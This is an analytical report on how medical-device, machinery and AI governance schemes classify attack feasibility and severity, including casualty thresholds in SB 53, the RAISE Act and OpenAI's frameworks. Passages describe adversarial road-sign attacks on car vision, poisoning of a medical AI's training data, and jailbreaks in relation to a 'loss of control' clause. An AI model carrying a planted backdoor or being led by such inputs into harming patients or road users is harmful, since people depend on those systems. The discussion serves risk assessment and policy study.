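IEC 62304, one of two separate systems that apply to software in medical devices, is the standard for how companies develop and maintain that software. It sorts the software into three safety classes. Broadly, class A software can't contribute to an unacceptable risk of harm, class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and class C software could cause a serious injury or death. According to MathWorks' *IEC 62304*, the class depends on the worst hazardous situation that a malfunction could cause, after accounting for risk controls outside the software.

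The edition in force dates from 2006. IEC's *Amendment 1*, from 2015, updated the classes "to include a risk-based approach", but manufacturers must still assume that the software will fail with a probability of 1. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, complains that manufacturers tend to overlook the accompanying explanation that this assumption applies only when choosing the class.

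The assumption happens to suit tampering. For example, an insulin pump may use AI to read a glucose sensor and set the dose. A large overdose can kill, so the dosing software is class C, and the assessor doesn't have to estimate whether a bug or a hacker is the more likely cause.

The allowance for outside controls suits bugs better than tampering. If a separate circuit physically limits how much insulin the pump can deliver in an hour, the manufacturer may be able to justify a lower class for the software. This is reasonable for bugs, since the circuit and the software are unlikely to fail together. But an attacker may try to disable both, so the circuit should count equally against tampering only if the attacker can't reach it through the software.

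NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft replaces the three classes with two levels, the higher of which merges B and C. Software that could cause a minor injury would then share a level with software that could kill. According to the Johner Institute, a German committee has discussed how manufacturers could partly restore the distinction in their own planning documents. In July 2026, the institute thought the new edition might not appear until 2029.

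IEC 62304 determines how carefully a company must develop its software, but it doesn't rate particular attacks. American manufacturers do that with the FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use, which recommends weighing how easily a weakness can be exploited against how severely patients could be harmed. The five-step severity scale comes from the medical risk standard ISO 14971 and runs from Negligible, for inconvenience or temporary discomfort, to Catastrophic, for a patient's death. The scale and the accompanying matrix are only examples, but the FDA wants the manufacturer to decide in every case whether the risk is "controlled" or "uncontrolled".

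In one of the FDA's examples, a researcher discovers that an unauthorised person could reprogram an implant such as a pacemaker or defibrillator, because the manufacturer built a fixed password into the software. Exploiting this weakness could kill, although the manufacturer knows of no case in which anyone has done so. The manufacturer rates exploitability as moderate and the risk as uncontrolled, then distributes an emergency patch within 60 days. It doesn't have to wait for an injury or estimate how many people want to attack the device.

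If a manufacturer has no data on probability, the FDA prefers a scoring system such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but it also accepts a reasonable worst-case estimate or a probability of one. The score reflects factors such as whether an attack works over a network, what privileges it needs, and whether working attack code already exists. A thermometer and an insulin pump could have the same exploitability score but need very different responses, because a false temperature reading usually does much less harm than a wrong dose of insulin.

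In its 2026 guidance, which covers devices that contain AI, the FDA recommends a security risk assessment separate from the ordinary safety assessment. It advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay its messages. An attacker can also endanger patients just by making machines unavailable. The FDA counts the resulting delay in treatment as a possible harm, and mentions a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients.

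The guidance isn't binding, but since March 2023 US law has required companies seeking approval for most new internet-capable devices to submit information on the devices' cybersecurity.

### Industrial machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies to machines sold in the EU from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation.

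That phrase treats some crimes involving machinery as reasonably foreseeable, whereas the AI Act leaves open whether crimes can be. Because the phrase refers only to third parties, it would cover a hacker who takes over a delivery robot more clearly than an employee who drives the robot at a cyclist.

CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard from one of Europe's standards bodies, gives the duty a rating system. CENELEC tells designers to ignore the likelihood that anyone will target their machine, because nobody can predict it. They consider only how likely an attack is to succeed, and give each safety function one of four security levels:

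| Level | When it applies to a function that could kill |
|---|---|
| SRSL0 | The safety system is completely isolated |
| SRSL1 | An attack could occur only under very specific circumstances |
| SRSL2 | An attack has a reasonable likelihood of occurring |
| SRSL3 | An attack is highly likely or almost certain, for example because the machine is on the internet |

If the harm would be reversible, a designer may choose SRSL1 for a function that would otherwise need SRSL2, or SRSL2 for one that would otherwise need SRSL3. Death is irreversible, so this reduction does not apply to functions that could kill someone. At SRSL1, the machine must check its software at startup, for instance with a checksum. At SRSL3, it must verify the software cryptographically at startup and during operation, and identify each user or device individually.

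The draft's main text contains the levels and their requirements. Its guidance on estimating an attack's chance of success is in an informative annex, so designers may use another method. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported on 5 October 2026 that a final draft had gone to a vote, so some of these details may have changed.

The draft also rests on CENELEC's debatable premise that weaknesses in security "cannot create new hazards" and can only defeat protections against hazards the designer has already identified. That is true if the original assessment covered everything the machine can physically do. But a designer thinking about accidents may have left out some combinations of movements because no plausible fault would produce them, and an attacker could choose those combinations.

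### What AI changes

Most of these methods assume that an attacker has to get into something, such as a network, a socket or a piece of software. AI also makes it possible to attack a machine through its normal sensor input. For example, someone can alter a road sign so that people still read it correctly but a car's camera software misreads it. The attacker doesn't have to touch the car or change its software.

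Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks of this kind on commercial traffic-sign recognition systems in a 2025 NDSS paper. Some attacks succeeded 100% of the time against particular functions, but they did not transfer reliably to other systems, and overall success rates were much lower than earlier academic work had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attack has to work continuously as the car approaches. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame, and the frames were independent, it would hide the sign for 20 frames in a row only about 12% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because a single false detection may persist.

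Assessors have to test the feasibility of these attacks on the actual product, because results from academic models alone would have overstated it for many cars, and the average would have obscured the functions that failed every time.

The machinery rules also don't clearly cover altered signs. CENELEC defines corruption as a modification of the machine's data, and altering a sign in front of the camera doesn't modify that data. A check for invalid inputs may not catch the attack, since the camera's image is valid. The Machinery Regulation's broader duty to withstand malicious attempts could still apply.

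An attack on training data can happen before the product exists. If someone corrupts the examples a pump's AI learns from, the finished software may give dangerous doses in rare circumstances. The software would still pass a cryptographic check, because the manufacturer signed the faulty version. The Machinery Regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings during a learning phase if they could create a hazard. This helps with machines that keep learning in use but does little about data corrupted earlier.

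Medical regulators have begun to address such tampering. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* lists compromised machine-learning libraries among the threats. The recommended defences it lists include authenticating data, checking the integrity of training data and continuously monitoring performance.

### How quickly the ratings age

A feasibility rating reflects what attackers could do when it was written. UL Solutions' *Threat Analyses and Risk Assessment in Practice* points out that manufacturers must protect a car for its whole lifetime, though they can't foresee what future attackers will be able to do. Industrial machines also have long lifetimes, often 20 years or more. The FDA expects exploitability to rise over a device's life, and says that if a hired tester exploited a weakness, real attackers will probably become more able to exploit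 it too.

AI tools could save attackers time and replace some of their expertise, and the ratings are sensitive to such changes. In the lane-keeping example, a tool that cut the internet attack from six months to one month would lower the attack's score from 26 to 13. This would raise its feasibility from Very low to High and its risk value from 2 to 5, without any change to the car.

AI would help less with the attack through the diagnostic socket. Even if it removed every point for time, expertise and product knowledge, 14 of the 24 points would remain, because the attacker would still need to get to the car with specialised equipment. The attack would rise only to Medium, with a risk value of 4. All 26 points for the internet attack come from those three factors, which software could reduce. Two attacks with similar ratings today can therefore have very different ratings later, and assessors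 can't see this from the final rating unless they also record where the points came from.

Publishing an attack tool can have the same effect without any AI. The six months is how long the first attacker needs. Once he posts a working tool online, the next person may need only an afternoon and no expertise.

These figures show how a rating would change if attacks became easier, but they don't measure how much easier AI has made attacks on cars or pumps. AI developers take the possibility seriously enough to set capability thresholds for hacking. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find weaknesses before sale, which would make attacks harder.

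One response is to assume capable attackers from the start. Before a device is sold, the FDA lets its manufacturer either assume the worst case for exploitability and add suitable controls, or justify a milder rating for the device's entire life. But if every attack counts as highly feasible, every function that could kill gets the maximum risk value, and engineers can no longer use the rating to decide which one to fix first. They would have to rank the functions by something else, such as how many machines one attack could reach.

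The alternative is to repeat the assessment whenever attackers' tools improve. This works for products that the manufacturer can still update. If a ten-year-old machine no longer receives updates, a new assessment may show that it has become dangerous, but the only remedy left may be to disconnect it.

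## How many deaths make a case severe

The severity scales for cars and medical devices reach their top class at a single death. Schemes for general-purpose AI usually set much higher thresholds, though these range from one death to more than a million.

### The definitions side by side

Two American states have set a casualty threshold in law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which it defines partly by how many people could die or be seriously injured. New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definition, set out in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

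OpenAI uses two thresholds for how many deaths make a case severe. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks. The threshold is much lower in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law.

The table also includes three schemes with other purposes. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The UK's National Risk Register ranks possible emergencies, from floods to terrorist attacks. The third is a 2026 Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

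| Scheme and term | Threshold | What the number is for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Reporting after the event |
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Deciding which risks a developer's framework must cover |
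| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people", or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | The same |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, "systemic risk" | "greater than 50 fatalities", or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Complying with those laws |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Choosing which abilities to track |
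| UK National Risk Register, fatality bands | 1–8, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000, more than 1,000 | Comparing national emergencies |
| 2026 Delphi survey, top band | More than a million deaths | Sorting experts' estimates |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the law's threshold as 50 or more people, but the statute requires more than 50. It also lists help with weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control as alternatives to the deaths, whereas under the statute a risk must meet the number and also involve one of these. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, describes this second requirement correctly.

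OpenAI's higher number may change. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify a new model.

### From 100 to 50

SB 53's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, used "mass casualties" without a number. SB 53 set a numerical threshold, which was lowered during 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, puts it at more than 100 people. The committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53* (2025), puts it at more than 50.

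Neither analysis explains the change. The September one lists changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, such as a higher revenue threshold for developers and lower fines. Halving the required number of victims broadened the bill, so it would not belong on that list. Legislators may have traded this change for the concessions, but the committee gives no sign of that.

According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, New York's original act covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. The March amendment changed that threshold. AI Law Wiki describes the amendment as an effort to bring the act closer to California's law, which is probably why New York made the change.

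### Leaving the number out

Google DeepMind chose not to set a number of deaths. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) describes severe harms as those consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, and gives the permanent destruction of humanity as a clear example. For less extreme cases, the paper argues that society, rather than the company, should decide whether a harm is severe, based on society's tolerance for risk and idea of harm.

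A company that profits from a model has an interest in a high threshold, so the concern about legitimacy is fair. But a developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for society to settle the question. If its staff disagree about whether 60 deaths would be severe, someone at the company will have to choose, and outsiders won't know what number that person had in mind.

Since the paper appeared, two legislatures have set thresholds of the kind it calls for. Google is almost certainly large enough for California's SB 53 to apply. If it does, Google's published framework must cover risks above the law's threshold, whatever its researchers mean by "severe".

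### Counting the dead or the injured too

SB 53 adds deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that seriously injured 51 people would pass the threshold even if it killed nobody. The statute doesn't define "serious injury", and the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't define "grave injury".

Whether a threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths matters because most mass attacks injure many people without killing them. In 2016, a gunman murdered 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, and wounded more than 50 others. The attack falls just short of a threshold of 50 if only deaths count, but passes it if even a few of the wounded count as seriously injured.

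OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers only to deaths, although it is meant to comply with California's SB 53, which also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would count as 70 under SB 53 but 30 under OpenAI's wording. The difference may have no legal effect, because OpenAI gives 50 deaths as one example of severe harm and elsewhere adopts the Californian definition by reference. But an employee who used the shorter wording as a checklist could wrongly conclude that such an attack fell below the threshold.

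Counting injuries makes a classification depend less on luck and medical care. Whether a victim dies often depends on how quickly an ambulance comes, which has nothing to do with the AI. However, deaths are easier to count and harder to dispute. A scheme could count both and give injuries less weight, for example by treating ten serious injuries as one death, but none of the schemes in the table does this.

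### One incident or a running total

The final version of SB 53 lowered the threshold from 100 deaths to 50, but it covers only harm from a single incident. The July version covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law can therefore be weaker than the draft when deaths are spread over several attacks. Suppose a group carries out six attacks in a month and kills 20 people each time. Under the July wording, the attacks could count as one course of conduct with 120 deaths, which is above the old threshold. Under the final wording, each attack probably counts separately, and 20 deaths is below the new one.

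It isn't always clear where one incident ends. On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers murdered 52 people in London, three of them on underground trains and the fourth on a bus about an hour later. The deadliest explosion killed 26 people, so the bombings pass SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths only if they count as one incident. Counting them separately would also move the attack from the UK register's 41–200 band to its 9–40 band. Most people would call the bombings a single attack because the bombers planned them together, but SB 53 doesn't define "incident", and no court seems to have defined it for this law.

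Even a broad definition of an incident does not combine harm caused by unrelated people. If a model helped 100 unrelated users murder one person each, 100 people would die, but each murder would be a separate incident far below the threshold. Only a running total, such as deaths per year, would include all 100 deaths.

Running totals also have a problem, because they depend on how many people use a product. Suppose one chatbot has 500 million users and another has 5 million, and one in ten million users of each commits a murder with the chatbot's help each year. The first chatbot would have 50 murders a year and the second would have one every two years, although the two are equally dangerous per user. The first still matters more to a regulator who wants to prevent deaths, but the rate per user is more informative to a developer comparing two models before release.

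### Money as an alternative

Under both state laws and both OpenAI documents, a case can also count as catastrophic because of financial damage, even if nobody dies. Under SB 53, for example, a cyberattack that destroyed $1.5 billion of property and hurt nobody would qualify if it met the other conditions, while a poisoning that killed 45 people would not.

Pairing a number of deaths with a sum of money implies a rough exchange rate between them, even if nobody intended one. The American military standard puts one death in the same class as a loss of $10 million. SB 53 pairs 50 people with $1 billion, or $20 million per person. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works out at $100 million per person. Of the three, OpenAI's framework gives financial damage the least weight relative to lives, and the military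 standard gives it the most. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation uses around $13 million for each death prevented when it assesses safety rules.

Deaths and damage count separately. An attack that killed 45 people and caused $900 million of damage would meet neither condition, although it would be worse than many attacks that met one. Both states also exclude falls in the value of a company's shares. Without that exclusion, a minor incident could count as catastrophic if share prices fell sharply after it.

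### How wide the bands are

SB 53 has a single severity threshold, so an attack that killed 51 people and a pandemic that killed five million would fall in the same class. That is acceptable for a law that only has to specify which risks a company must address, but the company can't use the class to decide which of those risks to address first.

The UK register does separate them. The upper limits of its first four bands are 8, 40, 200 and 1,000, so each is five times the one before. Bands spaced this way suit estimates that are only accurate to within a factor of two or three. If assessors expect an attack to kill 500 people but the true number could be half or double that, the range of 250 to 1,000 stays inside one band. An estimate of 60 with the same error runs from 30 to 120, which crosses both the UK boundary at 40 and the Californian one at 50. Any scheme with boundaries has this problem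 near them, and narrower bands would add more boundaries.

The term "highest severity class" means little without a number, because frameworks start their top bands at very different death tolls. The UK register's top band begins just above 1,000 deaths, so it would include both a chemical attack that killed 2,000 people and a pandemic. The Delphi survey's top band begins about a thousand times higher. Both thresholds are reasonable, because a government planning hospital capacity and a group of experts thinking about the survival of societies need different amounts of detail at the top of the scale.

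California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed anywhere from 51 to nearly 2,000 people would be catastrophic under the law but would fall below "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*, although 1,500 deaths would be severe in the everyday sense of the word.

### Sixty deaths under each scheme

In 2017, a gunman killed 60 people at a music festival in Las Vegas, the deadliest shooting by one person in modern American history. That death toll is just above California's threshold.

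Suppose someone kills 60 people in one attack with help from a frontier model, and nobody else is injured. In one version he uses a chemical weapon, with expert-level help from the model. In the other he uses conventional explosives.

| Scheme | Chemical weapon | Conventional explosives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident, if the AI directly or indirectly led to a death | The same |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic, if the model materially contributed | Not catastrophic |
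| RAISE Act as amended | The same as SB 53 | Not catastrophic |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Systemic | Above the number, but outside the listed categories |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Below severe harm | Below severe harm |
| UK National Risk Register | Third of five fatality bands | The same |
| 2026 Delphi survey | Below the top band | Below the top band |
| Google DeepMind | Undecided | Undecided |

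The *Preparedness Framework* can still require safeguards against attacks that kill too few people to count as severe harm. OpenAI uses severe harm to decide which AI abilities to track, and it tracks help with chemical and biological weapons because the worst attacks could kill thousands. The safeguards it then requires would also apply to someone planning to kill 60 people with these weapons. The threshold would matter more for a kind of attack that could kill 60 people but never thousands, because OpenAI might not track the ability to help with it.

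### Why the weapon matters in California

The 60 deaths pass California's threshold in both versions, so the difference comes from the list of qualifying conduct. The frontier model must be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
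- evading the control of its developer or user.

Conventional explosives don't fit the first item, even though they are made of chemicals, because a chemical weapon in the usual legal sense kills by poisoning. The second item doesn't apply because a human planned and carried out the attack, and the model only advised him. It could apply if a model piloted an armed drone and chose the victims itself.

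The third item is less clear if the attacker used a jailbreak to get answers, because the model then did something its developer had tried to prevent. But the model was following its user's instructions, and it was the user who evaded the developer's control. Reading "evading control" to include every successful jailbreak would make a clause about runaway AI cover almost all misuse, which legislators probably didn't intend. A conventional attack carried out with a chatbot's advice is therefore outside the definition, however many people it kills.

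The second item leaves a similar gap for cyberattacks. If a hacker used a model to shut down a hospital's equipment and 60 patients died, the item would not cover the case as long as he was supervising the model. The July draft's list was wider, because it covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but 60 deaths would have been too few to meet that draft's threshold.

To explain the list, the committee cited a report that the governor had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report recommended focusing on risks beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. In the committee's view, everything on the list used to require expert-level knowledge. People have long committed shootings and bombings without AI, so a law about new dangers can leave them out.

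The committee's reasoning works well for a gunman who asks a chatbot a few general questions, but less well for a complicated conventional attack in which the model supplied knowledge the attacker could not have found elsewhere. SB 53 separately excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, which covers most ordinary advice. The list also excludes help with conventional weapons that was *not* publicly available, and the committee's reasoning does not justify that exclusion.

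The definition in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the death threshold but not the list of conduct, so 60 deaths from a conventional bomb would seem to qualify. However, OpenAI then sorts risks into cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The framework has no category for conventional weapons and no tiers for assessing them.

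### Attacks below the thresholds

Police and companies have documented several attacks by people who had used a chatbot beforehand. All of them fall far below 50 deaths.

On 1 January 2025, a vehicle exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving American soldier, had shot himself moments earlier, and seven other people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition while preparing. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available online and had warned him against illegal activity.

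On 17 May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. A federal criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice cited records showing that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but didn't establish that he would have failed without the program.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June for content related to violence. Its staff considered telling the police at the time, but decided the account did not show the credible and imminent danger the company required for a referral. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack. The company had noticed a warning sign, but the ban does not show that the chatbot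 helped with the killings.

None of these attacks would count as catastrophic under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, because the casualty numbers are too small and the conduct isn't on the list. Both laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents". A single death can qualify as one, but only if it results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from loss of control of the model. Asking a chatbot questions as an ordinary customer involves neither.

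Of the legal definitions, only the EU's has a death threshold low enough to cover the three cases, and it still might not cover them. It requires the chatbot to have led to the death at least indirectly, and no one has publicly established that in any of the cases. The attacks also happened outside the EU, and the first two came before August 2025, when the duty to report serious incidents began to apply to the most capable general-purpose models. So it's quite possible that no scheme in the table would have required a report on any of them.

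The definitions also leave open whether to count the attacker's death. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, the attacker was the only person who died, and a literal reading of "the death of a person" includes him. Tumbler Ridge would fall in the lowest band of the UK scale if only the eight victims are counted, but in the second if the attacker is included. It makes more sense to exclude the attacker when measuring harm to others, but when a chatbot may have encouraged a suicidal man, his death is part of the harm.

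### The case for mass-casualty thresholds

OpenAI says it set its threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards cover many lesser harms. A company has a limited number of specialists in biological weapons, and if every possible killing were in the top class, their work would have to compete for attention with thousands of other cases.

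Murdering one person also takes less help than murdering thousands. Most murderers use a gun, a knife or their hands, and don't need AI to explain how. Lack of knowledge may be a large part of what stops people from committing mass murder with a biological weapon, so AI could make the most difference there.

A rule that registered every killing by a user would also produce many false leads. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in 100,000 of them kills somebody in a given year. That makes 5,000 killers, and many will have asked the chatbot something in the weeks before, about recipes, football or their divorce. Thousands of the resulting reports would concern killings in which the chatbot played no part, and the company would have to search a great many private conversations to find the few in which it did.

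A high threshold also keeps the severe class useful for deciding whether to release a model. If a plausible contribution to one death were enough to withhold a model, no developer could release a general-purpose chatbot.

### The case for counting single deaths

Ordinary murders kill far more people than spectacular attacks. The United Nations estimated that about 458,000 people died by homicide in 2021. If AI raised that number by one percent, it would cause around 4,600 additional deaths a year. That is more than 90 times California's threshold, yet the deaths could all occur in incidents too small to meet it. There is no evidence that AI has had such an effect, but a single-incident threshold would not require anyone to look for it.

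People can also learn from small cases before a large one happens. Aviation became safer partly because investigators study minor accidents and near misses. If AI developers only had to report attacks with more than 50 victims, there might be no earlier reports to learn from before a disaster. The Tumbler Ridge case, for example, raised the question of when a company should tell the police about a user, and the same question would apply to someone planning to kill hundreds.

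A high severity class does not have to mean a ban. Carmakers and medical device makers put a single death in their top severity class and still sell their products, because they combine severity with likelihood or with how hard an attack would be.

These arguments concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The number of deaths that triggers a report can be low, but the number that helps decide whether a company may release a model has to be higher, because an unnecessary report takes a few hours while an unnecessary refusal keeps the model from everyone. California and New York already use two numbers this way for stolen and runaway models, with a report required after one death, but they don't do so for malicious misuse by a customer.

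Extending the lower number to malicious misuse would require a rule about which deaths to report. A rule covering every death where the killer used the chatbot would be too broad, as the example of the 5,000 killers shows. Companies can rarely know within days whether the chatbot caused a death, so a rule limited to those deaths would be too narrow. A workable rule might cover any death where the killer had discussed the attack, or how to carry it out, with the chatbot. Las Vegas and Palm Springs would probably meet this rule if the attacker's own death counted. Tumbler Ridge might also meet it, depending on what was in the conversations.

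## What counts as the worst case

A fatality threshold sorts attacks by how many people they kill. An attack that hasn't happened has no death toll, so assessors have to choose a figure from the range of possible outcomes. Some schemes use an average. Many others use the "worst case", a term that has at least four different meanings across these schemes.

To compare the definitions, suppose someone tries to kill people with the help of an AI system. The attempt kills nobody with probability 90%, one person with probability 9%, 60 people with probability 0.9% and 5,000 people with probability 0.1%. These figures are invented, and nobody has figures this precise for a real attack.

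### Five definitions

The *worst conceivable outcome* is the most harmful result that is possible, however unlikely. In the example it is 5,000 deaths, because the list stops there, but real lists have no obvious end. Clarke, a sociologist, said that "worst cases can always be worse," and he argued in *Worst Cases* (2005) that people should think about extreme outcomes more often. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that year, but Clarke had expected even more damage, because the forecasts had both the Mississippi and the nearby lake flooding the city.

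Safety engineers usually define the worst case as the *worst credible outcome*, the most harmful result they could reasonably expect to see. The 1993 edition of the American military standard rated hazards by the "worst credible mishap". In the Federal Aviation Administration's safety manual for air traffic control, an outcome is credible if it is reasonable to expect the necessary conditions to coincide during the system's working life. The worst credible outcome of misuse therefore depends on how many attempts the system will face. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of killing 60 people or more and a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000, then over 100 attempts there is a 63% chance that at least one kills 60 or more, but only a 10% chance that one kills 5,000. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of 5,000 deaths rises to 63%. A widely used system can therefore have a deadlier worst credible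 outcome than an equally capable one that few people use.

The UK government plans for the *reasonable worst case*, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) describes as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". *Health Security Risk Assessment HSRA 2025 edition* (UK government, 2025) uses the same idea for health hazards and adds that the scenario is not a prediction of what is most likely. In the example, the reasonable worst case is 60 deaths if the assessor excludes a 0.1% chance as highly unlikely, and 5,000 if not.

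A *percentile* sets the cut-off by probability alone. The 99th percentile is the lowest death toll that at least 99% of attempts stay at or below. Here 99% of attempts kill at most one person, so the 99th percentile is 1. The 99.9th is 60. EU insurance law sets a cut-off this way, requiring insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

Percentiles can jump after a tiny change in probability and miss a huge change in the rarest outcome. If the probability of 60 deaths rose from 0.9% to 0.91%, the 99th percentile would jump from 1 to 60. If the rarest outcome killed five million people instead of 5,000, neither percentile would change. Bank regulators had a similar problem with rare losses, and in 2016 they replaced a percentile in their rules on trading risk with the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. In the example, nine in ten of the worst 1% of attempts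 kill 60 people and one in ten kills 5,000, so the average is 554 deaths.

AI frameworks don't seem to use percentiles of deaths. Raman and colleagues come closest, suggesting that a developer could check whether the average *uplift* in its tests, or the upper end of the confidence interval, is below a threshold. Uplift is how much more people can achieve with the AI than with other tools. But the interval only reflects how unsure the testers are about the average, so it doesn't show how bad a rare attack could be. A developer could test thousands of people and get a very narrow interval, yet still know little about an attack that kills 5,000 people but occurs only once in a thousand attempts.

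*Expected harm* is the average number of deaths, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

0.09 × 1 + 0.009 × 60 + 0.001 × 5,000 = 5.63

Some researchers would rather classify by expected harm than by the worst case. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society in Oxford University's AI governance programme. It defines risk tiers as categories based on expected harm, each with precautions that the developer has fixed in advance.

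The table applies the UK register's five fatality bands and California's threshold of more than 50 people to each definition.

| Definition | Deaths in the example | UK fatality band | Above California's number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst conceivable | 5,000 | 5 | Yes |
| Worst credible, over 1,000 attempts | 5,000 | 5 | Yes |
| Worst credible, over 100 attempts | 60 | 3 | Yes |
| Reasonable worst case | 60 or 5,000 | 3 or 5 | Yes |
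| Average of the worst 1% | 554 | 4 | Yes |
| 99.9th percentile | 60 | 3 | Yes |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 1 | No |
| Expected harm | 5.63 | 1 | No |

The same attempt can fall in the lowest band or the highest, depending on which definition of the worst case is used. Only the 5,000 figure would reach the "thousands" of deaths in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. A carmaker would not need to choose between these definitions, because every figure in the table is at least one death, which is enough to put a fault in the top severity class.

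### How the UK excludes the implausible

Two assessors can easily disagree about what "highly unlikely" means if they have no number. The classified National Security Risk Assessment, on which the public register is based, has one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an internal guide to it as evidence. In general, a scenario must have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. (One passage also gives this as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million and presumably a mistake.)

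This minimum probability is low. If someone made an attempt like the one in the example every ten years, the chance of 5,000 deaths in any one year would be about 1 in 10,000, ten times the minimum. An assessor could exclude the 5,000 deaths on this ground only if attempts happened less than once a century.

Attacks can also qualify without a probability. The guide accepts credible evidence that someone has the intent and capability to carry out the attack, and that the country is vulnerable to it. This is useful for AI misuse because nobody has good figures on how often people will try. Because the test includes capability, an attack that doesn't qualify today could qualify once a new model gives a group that wants to carry it out the knowledge it lacks.

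The government then estimates the likelihood of each scenario, over two years for attacks and five years for other risks, because malicious threats change faster. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* says two years is too short and argues for at least ten. It also objects that the method is subjective, since someone must decide what is reasonable. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a government-commissioned review, likewise notes that each organisation defines "worst-case" for itself.

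### The argument for classifying by the worst outcome

Supporters of worst-case classification can argue as follows:

1. People who want to kill will try to bring about the worst outcome, while accidents happen more or less at random.
2. Deaths are irreversible, so precautions have to come before the attack.
3. Nobody knows how probable each outcome is.
4. When a harm is irreversible and its probability is unknown, assessors should choose precautions to fit the worst outcome.
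5. Assessors should therefore classify an AI system by the worst outcome it could help to cause.

The premise about intent is true of only some attackers. A terrorist group may want as many victims as possible, but many murderers want to kill one particular person. Even someone who wants to kill 5,000 people will often fail, and in the example 90% of attempts kill nobody. Intent is a good reason to think the worst outcome is more probable than accident records suggest, but not to treat it as certain.

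In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an option to prevent it later. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers has such an option, because it can withdraw the model. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively do this after publishing the model's weights. Irreversibility is therefore a strong argument for caution about publishing weights. But it doesn't help an assessor choose between 60 deaths and 5,000, because a single death is irreversible too.

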